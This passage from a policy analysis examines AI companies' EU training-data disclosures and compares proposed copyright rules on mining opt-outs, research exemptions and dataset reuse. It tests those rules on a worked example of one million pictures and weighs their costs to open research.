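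Even so, the company disclosed more in the EU template than it had volunteered before. Its *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), a web page from June, begins with a list of sources that includes private data, paid contractors and synthetic data, but no public datasets.

**GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one public dataset, text from Common Crawl, without a date or a link. OpenAI also ticked images, audio and video but named no public dataset for them. As with FLUX 3, this omission is correct only if OpenAI used at least 34 datasets of each type. OpenAI describes the smaller datasets as including "image-text datasets" and scientific material. LAION's lists would fit that description, as would many others.

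OpenAI wrote a sentence about categories of sources, such as academic repositories and government sites, instead of listing the domains it crawled. The Commission's notice refers to a "summarised narrative form", which gives OpenAI an argument for this approach. However, the template itself requires providers to list the top 10 per cent of domain names.

OpenAI says its own crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. Either someone else gathered the earliest material or the dates refer to something other than collection. The summary does not identify an earlier collector.

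OpenAI writes that it also takes steps to apply opt-outs to public web datasets, including robots.txt rules that block its crawler, GPTBot, where it can find them. If it does this, it no longer uses Common Crawl's archive to get pages from sites that admit Common Crawl but block GPTBot. But OpenAI does not state which date's rules it checks, so a newspaper that blocked GPTBot in 2023 cannot tell whether OpenAI removed articles that Common Crawl had saved in 2019.

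Nvidia's summary for Nemotron Nano v2 12B VL, a model that processes text, images and video, shows that a company can name its datasets. An appendix links to public sources, including ActivityNet, which university researchers assembled from YouTube videos, and Kinetics, another collection of YouTube clips made for research on recognising human actions. Readers can therefore tell that Nvidia trained a commercial model on research datasets.

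Readers have to work out the rest themselves, because Nvidia does not report the licences of these datasets, the legal ground on which their makers copied the clips, or whether it fetched the videos from YouTube itself. It left the list of crawled domains blank and wrote that the names of third-party crawlers were "unknown". It also gave the amount of video as between 10,000 and one billion hours. The template's range stops at one million, so this is probably a mistake, but nobody seems to have corrected it.

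### What a company's own statement can prove

When a company names a dataset it used, that is strong evidence of use, because the admission can be used against the company. Creators whose clips are in ActivityNet could use Nvidia's appendix in this way, as those who sued Apple use Apple's paper. A company can also be fined for a false entry.

A dataset's absence from a provider's summary is weak evidence that the provider did not use it. The dataset may have been below the 3 per cent threshold, private, or used for a model that the Act does not cover, or the provider may have failed to list it. The AI Office can demand documents to find out why, but it does not check individual works, and rightholders cannot demand anything under Article 53. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightholders on request whether they scraped a particular website, but this is voluntary and does not cover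 works obtained through someone else's dataset.

The summaries cannot help rightholders assess how far a provider met the conditions for lawful mining when the data came from a nonprofit or university. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the summaries will help rightholders make this assessment in general, and Advocate General Szpunar made a similar suggestion in the Google case. But a provider that used a public dataset does not have to report the day or the country in which it made its copy, and both affect whether the general mining exception covers that copy. A photographer who finds LAION-5B in a summary knows that the company used the list, but not whether it downloaded a particular picture, whether the picture carried an opt-out that day, or whether EU law applied to the download.

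Companies also have reasons not to give fuller answers. Naming a dataset can invite a lawsuit, while writing "publicly available data" has so far risked little more than a low grade from researchers in Dublin. Open Future, which campaigned for a stricter template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office replaced exact figures on the size and composition of datasets with broad ranges. Exact sizes would make it easier to test a claim like "N/a", but they would not reveal the legal ground on which a dataset's first collector copied the works, which the company may never have known.

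## Proposed rules, tested on a worked example

Lawmakers, creators' groups, libraries and AI companies have all proposed rules that affect the gap between what researchers may copy and what companies may. A worked example with invented numbers makes the proposals easier to compare.

### One million pictures and 100,000 opt-outs

A German university downloads one million pictures from the open web to study how people caption photographs. Copyright protects every picture, the owners posted them online themselves, and the owners of 100,000 have validly opted out of data mining. A company wants to train an image generator on the same pictures and sell access to it. The number of pictures the university and the company may each copy without a licence depends on where the copying takes place.

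| Place of copying | University, for non-commercial research | Company, for a commercial model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| United Kingdom | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Japan | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The difference is the most that a research exemption could add to the company's training data. In the UK, it includes 900,000 pictures whose owners never objected, because British law has no exception for commercial mining. The Japanese figure assumes that nobody sells these pictures as a database for analysis and that the company does not want its model to reproduce them.

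The rest of the example takes place in the EU. The university can publish a list of the web addresses, hand over the files, or train a model on all one million pictures and release the weights. In this example, the weights contain no recognisable copy of any picture.

If everyone obeyed present law, a company working from the list would leave out the 100,000 pictures and would never receive the files. Both protections are weak in practice, because the list does not show which pictures carry an opt-out and photographers cannot see who has the files. But if Ørstavik is right that a research body may train a model under the exemption and then release it, the law lets the company use all the model's weights despite the 100,000 opt-outs.

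The next table shows how many of the 100,000 pictures each proposed rule would keep out of the company's model if everyone obeyed that rule and no other.

| Proposed rule | List | Files | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out field, with a new check at download | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Opt-out register, if 40,000 of the owners register | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Duty to check other people's datasets | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
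| Ban on transfer and change of purpose | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Research-only licence | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Owners' permission for commercial use of research results | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Payment to owners | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal of unlawful models from the EU market | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

Several of these rules appear in the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution of 10 March. The European Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that it was preparing a review of the directive, including the mining exceptions. On 29 September it opened a consultation that also covers copyright and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). MLex's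 *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that a legislative proposal could follow in early 2027.

### An opt-out field for every picture

The university could record, beside each picture's address, whether the picture had an opt-out on the day of the crawl, what form the opt-out took, and which exception the university relied on. Anyone who passed the list on would have to keep this information. At one character per picture, the opt-outs for all 5.85 billion entries in LAION-5B would fill less than 6 gigabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. Reading the opt-outs costs more, particularly when owners write them in ordinary language, but the collector's software already visits the sites.

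The field soon goes out of date. Suppose the owners of another 50,000 pictures opt out between the university's crawl and the company's download. A company that relied on the field would copy 900,000 pictures when it could lawfully copy only 850,000. So it has to check again on the day it downloads, which Article 4 in effect already requires. The field is still useful, especially when a company receives files instead of downloading the pictures from the original sites. The field may then be its only warning, and once warned, it cannot easily claim it did not know.

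The Parliament's nearest equivalent is a proposal to let owners watermark their works, require AI providers to leave the watermarks intact, and make providers offer search tools that detect them. A watermark inside a picture is harder to lose than a column in a table, because people who adapt datasets often drop the licence label and would drop an opt-out column just as easily. A collector could also evade the column requirement by entering "not checked" for every work, unless the rule made that unlawful.

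### A register of opt-outs

Owners could instead opt out once, in a central register. The Parliament proposed that the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) manage a list of exclusions in a few standard formats. The Commission is finishing a study of a register that would use digital fingerprints, codes that software computes from a work's content. The company would compute a code for each picture and drop any picture whose code was in the register.

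A robots.txt file covers only its own site, so if 20,000 of the opted-out pictures also appear on fan pages, a crawler can collect them there without encountering an opt-out. A register of fingerprints would catch those copies, at least where the fingerprint still matched after cropping or recolouring.

But the register would cover only pictures that somebody had registered. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, does not let states make copyright depend on formalities such as registration. The Commission says the register must not circumvent this rule and calls the register a "complementary" tool, and the Parliament wants earlier refusals to remain valid. So if the owners of 40,000 pictures register, the other 60,000 opt-outs still count, and a company that checks only the register infringes copyright in those pictures.

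Public money would probably pay for the register, companies would pay for the checks, and photographers would spend some time. Support for common standards is unusually broad. *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points from Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the best-known open licences, includes an EU register. Biga (2026) argues in *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, that an opt-out works only if owners express it in a standard machine-readable form. Developers of public-interest models would also benefit from common standards. In *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, an interview study of such projects, Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) found that the lack of standard information on opt-outs makes it harder for them to comply.

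The opposition comes from part of the technology industry. In *Copyright & AI*, a post on a trade association's blog, Wham (2026) objects that compulsory opt-out mechanisms would make AI development more expensive without being effective, and prefers international standards. This objection is weaker against a voluntary register than a compulsory one, and standards alone would not help the owner whose picture has been reposted on a fan page.

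### A duty to check other people's datasets

An earlier draft of the EU's Code of Practice included a mild duty of this kind, but the final version does not. The Parliament wants a much stronger duty, which would require providers to publish an itemised list of every protected work they trained on, wherever the training took place. If a provider did not meet its transparency duties, courts would presume that it had used a protected work until it proved otherwise.

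Suppose one of the photographers who opted out sues the company, which has disclosed only that it used "public image datasets". Today the photographer has to prove that the company copied the picture. Under the presumption, the company would have to open its records and show that it did not copy it. If the company lost, it would also pay the photographer's reasonable legal costs.

At present a company gains from not asking where its data came from, because it is harder to sue if it doesn't know. The presumption in the Parliament's rule would remove this incentive, because a company without records would lose cases that it might have won with them.

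The burden falls on the company. It looks manageable for pictures, since LAION has already published an itemised list with 5.85 billion entries. Text is harder because one web page can quote several authors and, since copyright needs no registration, there is no complete database of owners to check the page against. Companies will also object that such a list exposes trade secrets, as xAI has argued in California. The Parliament answers that merely identifying other people's works reveals no trade secret. The Commission has accepted neither the itemised list nor the presumption, and says only that it will explore whether owners need further help in getting information.

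The company should have to ask whether it could lawfully have copied each picture itself. If it only has to ask whether the supplier obeyed the law, the university can truthfully say yes, and all 100,000 pictures stay in the dataset.

### A ban on passing copies on

Britain's section 29A bars people from passing on research copies or using them for another purpose. An EU version would give photographers a claim over the files against both the university and the company.

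A uniform ban on sharing, on the British pattern, would do nothing about the list, so LAION could carry on as before. It would restrict researchers who want to share files with each other. COMMUNIA's *Submission to the Call for Evidence* (2026), from a network that campaigns for the public domain, counts 20 member states that let researchers share protected material in some form and seven that allow no sharing. The ban would end that freedom in the 20 states, although the transfers photographers fear are those to companies. The German rule, which allows sharing within a defined research group, protects the 100,000 pictures equally well and restricts researchers less.

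### Research-only licences

A university can release its data or model for research only without any new legislation. *SHARE*, for example, has a non-commercial licence. Its developers considered the permissive MIT licence, which would have suited open-source principles, but decided that it would invite exploitation. They also banned distillation, so that companies could not get around the ban on commercial use by training their own models on the output.

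If the German university used such a licence, a company that obeyed it would use none of the 100,000 pictures, whatever the university released. The company would also lose the other 900,000, although it could lawfully have copied those itself. This would most affect small firms that cannot train their own models.

Photographers cannot enforce the licence, because they are not parties to it. The university would have to notice the breach and pay for the lawsuit. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, and if it does not, the licence may not bind a company that gets the file from somebody else. The ban on distillation is especially hard to police, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can generate text or pictures on their own computers, where the university cannot see it.

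Public funders may also object. According to COMMUNIA, many publicly funded projects must release models on terms that allow companies to use them. Techdirt's *Public AI, Built On Open Source, Is The Way Forward* reports copyright policy specialist Paul Keller's argument that the research exemption gives institutions a further reason to release their work as open source. The SHARE developers relied on the same exemption and reached the opposite conclusion. Both choices are lawful if the weights contain no copies, so under voluntary licences the photographers' protection depends on which university collected their pictures.

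### Permission for commercial use

The Parliament would take that choice away from universities. It asked the Commission to ensure that research itself remains unrestricted, and that people can use the results commercially once they have "adequate authorisations" from rightholders. This is the only legislative proposal here that covers the weights.

The rule can be read in two ways. One reading is that the company needs permission from the owners of all one million pictures before it can sell a product built on the university's model. Yet it could train its own model on 900,000 of them without asking anyone. Hardly any company would then choose the university's model, so the rule would mainly harm publicly funded research.

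If the company needs permission only for works it could not have mined itself, it has to get permission for 100,000 pictures. That reading puts the company in the same position it would have had under Article 4 without the university. It would prevent the lawful form of laundering that Ørstavik's interpretation allows, without affecting owners who never opted out.

The university could comply by leaving the 100,000 pictures out of any model meant for release. If it also wanted a model trained with them for its own research, it would have to train twice, a real burden for a small project. The SHARE developers, who had grants from Nvidia and a Dutch research fund, needed about 5,800 hours of chip time for the first 15 per cent of training their larger model, which implies nearly 40,000 hours for the whole run.

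Some public projects already act as if this rule existed. COMMUNIA reports that developers who qualify for the research exemption feel they must rely on Article 4 instead, because they have to let companies use the result. It wants the law to specify that releasing weights openly is compatible with the research exemption. In the worked example, that would confirm that all 100,000 opted-out pictures may be used to train a commercial model. The Commission has so far promised only to examine the mining exceptions and has not taken a position on the permission rule.

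### Payment

The owners of the 100,000 pictures refused to have them used, and paying them would not keep the pictures out of the model. A rule that required only payment would let companies override a refusal for a fee. The Parliament seems to recognise this, since it asked for payment for past uses while insisting that companies respect refusals. It also rejected a global licence in return for a flat fee.

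COMMUNIA and Creative Commons propose a levy on commercial AI, with none of the proceeds going to individual owners. COMMUNIA's version would fund libraries, scientific repositories, projects such as Wikipedia and public-interest AI, because commercial models depend on them and AI crawlers have raised their running costs. Creative Commons' list explicitly rules out a remuneration right.

Suppose the company earns 10 million euros a year from its image generator and pays a 1 per cent levy, or 100,000 euros. That comes to 10 cents a picture if it is shared among the owners of all one million pictures, or one euro a picture if it is shared only among the owners of the opted-out ones. Under COMMUNIA's plan the photographers receive nothing directly. The levy has a practical advantage over every other rule because nobody has to trace a picture through a dataset to collect it. A company could still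 reduce what it owes by bundling the generator with other products and attributing most of the income to them.

### Taking models off the market

The Parliament wants EU copyright law to apply to any generative model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it, and wants to bar models that do not comply. The company could still sell a barred model elsewhere. The Parliament did not go as far as the harshest remedy, which would be to delete models trained on opted-out works.

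Of these proposals, the Parliament's rule best addresses training abroad. If the company downloads the list to Tokyo and trains on all one million pictures, Japanese law allows the copying, but the rule would stop the company from selling the model in Germany. The rule would not apply to a model that the university had lawfully trained under the research exemption, because nobody would have broken EU copyright law in making it.

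The resolution does not state how serious a breach must be. Read literally, it would bar the model over one overlooked opt-out in a million. The company would then have to retrain on the remaining pictures, which would take almost as much computation as the first run. Even leaving out all 100,000 would save only about a tenth. Businesses that had built products on the model would lose it through no fault of their own. Regulators would probably hesitate to use so blunt a penalty, and the UK government has already declined to propose a similar rule.

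An order to delete the model would be stricter in principle, but it could not remove copies of the weights that other people had already downloaded, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows. Before complying, a company could also use the model to generate training images for its replacement.

### Evasion by design

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian study "avoision", or evasion within the letter of the law, and identify three kinds under the AI Act. A firm can stay outside the Act's scope, fit within an exemption, or avoid a category that brings heavier duties. All three tactics would also work under the copyright proposals.

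The company can avoid a transfer ban by asking the university for a list of the pictures instead of the files, and it can avoid EU copyright law by copying them in Japan. It can benefit from a research exemption by giving computing time to an independent institute, in which it holds no shares or board seats, and waiting for the institute to publish a model. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* points out that EU legislation contains little formal definition of scientific research, although research has had special treatment since 1992, so it would be hard to show that the institute's work did not count as research. If only third-party datasets need checking, the company can download the pictures on the university's list itself and call them its own crawl.

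A company that loses one route can move to the next. If a ban stops it from receiving files, it can take the list. If checking opt-outs then removes 100,000 pictures, it can wait for the university's weights. If it needs permission to use the weights, it can have the university's model generate ten million new pictures and train on those. Its records would then show only synthetic data, and the new pictures need not resemble any photographer's work.

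The last step is the hardest to prevent. A permission rule could cover the output of research models too, but it would also apply to a student who sold a poster made with the university's model, and so restrict far more people than the 100,000 opt-outs justify. A ban on training competing models on the output, as in the SHARE licence, is narrower, though someone still has to detect the breach.

Rules about the collector are the easiest to get around, because the company can find another collector or another form of release. A rule about what the company itself may copy is harder to avoid. If the company would not have been allowed to copy a picture itself, it should not matter whether it received the picture as a web address, a file or part of a research model. Such a rule still needs records, so the permission rule would achieve little without the opt-out field and the presumption of use.

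### The cost to open research

Libraries, research groups and open-source developers object that stricter rules would hurt public research more than companies. Their evidence is mostly about legal uncertainty. In a study commissioned by COMMUNIA, Drabczyk and Tarkowski identify doubts about AI training under the mining exceptions and about sharing datasets as the biggest legal challenges for open language models. According to COMMUNIA, some research organisations do not use the exceptions, and some libraries and museums hesitate to provide their digitised collections. Large companies can bear the legal risk, so they continue their work.

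*Ten Findings Policymakers Should Read Before Proposing Research Rights Reform* (Wyber, 2026) makes the case for Knowledge Rights 21, a campaign for library and research rights. Wyber interprets EU-commissioned evidence as showing that European research gains more from more ambitious reform.

Interviews with a few projects can show that people are worried, but not how much research Europe has lost. They are evidence against vague rules as much as strict ones. A clear rule that researchers must drop opted-out pictures from commercial releases would reduce the doubt COMMUNIA describes, though it would also remove the 100,000 pictures.

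The United States has tried strict conditions. The law on digital locks, under which YouTube creators are suing AI companies, binds researchers too, but every three years the Library of Congress grants exemptions. Howard-Sukhil (2024), in *Text and Data Mining under U.S. Copyright Law*, describes the exemption for researchers who mine books and films. It comes with these conditions:

- the researcher must belong to a nonprofit university;
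- the university must own its copies or have a licence without a time limit;
- the university must store the copies securely;
- researchers may not send copies to another university, even one that has bought the same works.

The work was for Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that had petitioned for the exemption and wanted a broader one. It draws on interviews in late 2023 with about 40 scholars and library staff.

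One scholar estimated that it took a thousand hours to buy tens of thousands of e-books, remove their copy protection and clean the text. Because researchers cannot share the resulting collection, those at other universities have to repeat the work, and interviewees said that funders do not want to pay for the same collection twice. Independent scholars cannot use the exemption.

Without an agreed standard, the security condition requires each university to protect the copies as it protects its own highly confidential information. At a university with a hospital, that can mean storing novels like patient records, in systems that outside colleagues are not allowed to use. The condition was meant to keep copies safe, but one librarian said that, as a result, shared collections almost always end up on services such as Google Drive or Dropbox instead of the university's own systems.

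The interviews do not show how many projects failed. The same scholars called the exemption "game-changing" because film researchers previously had no lawful way to get their material. The Library of Congress also relaxed the conditions in October 2024. Researchers may now use a collection at another university for their own new projects, as long as the copies stay where they are.

The American experience is a good argument against a transfer ban that covers other researchers, but a weak one against an opt-out field or a duty on companies to check, because neither stops a scholar from copying or sharing anything. The burden of those rules falls on the collector, who must keep records, and on the company.

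Creative Commons and COMMUNIA go further and want researchers to have a right to share the datasets they mine. Creative Commons would let researchers communicate the datasets to the public so that others can repeat the work. In the example, the researchers could put all one million pictures on a public page. The company still could not lawfully copy the 100,000 pictures under Article 4, but it could get them in one download. COMMUNIA also wants to exempt institutions that act in good faith from paying damages. With both changes, photographers could not sue the university for publishing the files and would have to identify the company instead.

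Other researchers can check a study without its data being open to public download. HathiTrust, a digital library that American universities share, lets scholars analyse whole books inside a secure computer environment, and its staff inspect anything they want to take out. The German university could offer its million pictures in the same way, without giving a company any of the files. HathiTrust's system is slow, and scholars without programming experience struggle with it. A member of staff told Howard-Sukhil that there is no money to redesign it, so legislators who chose this solution would also have to fund it.
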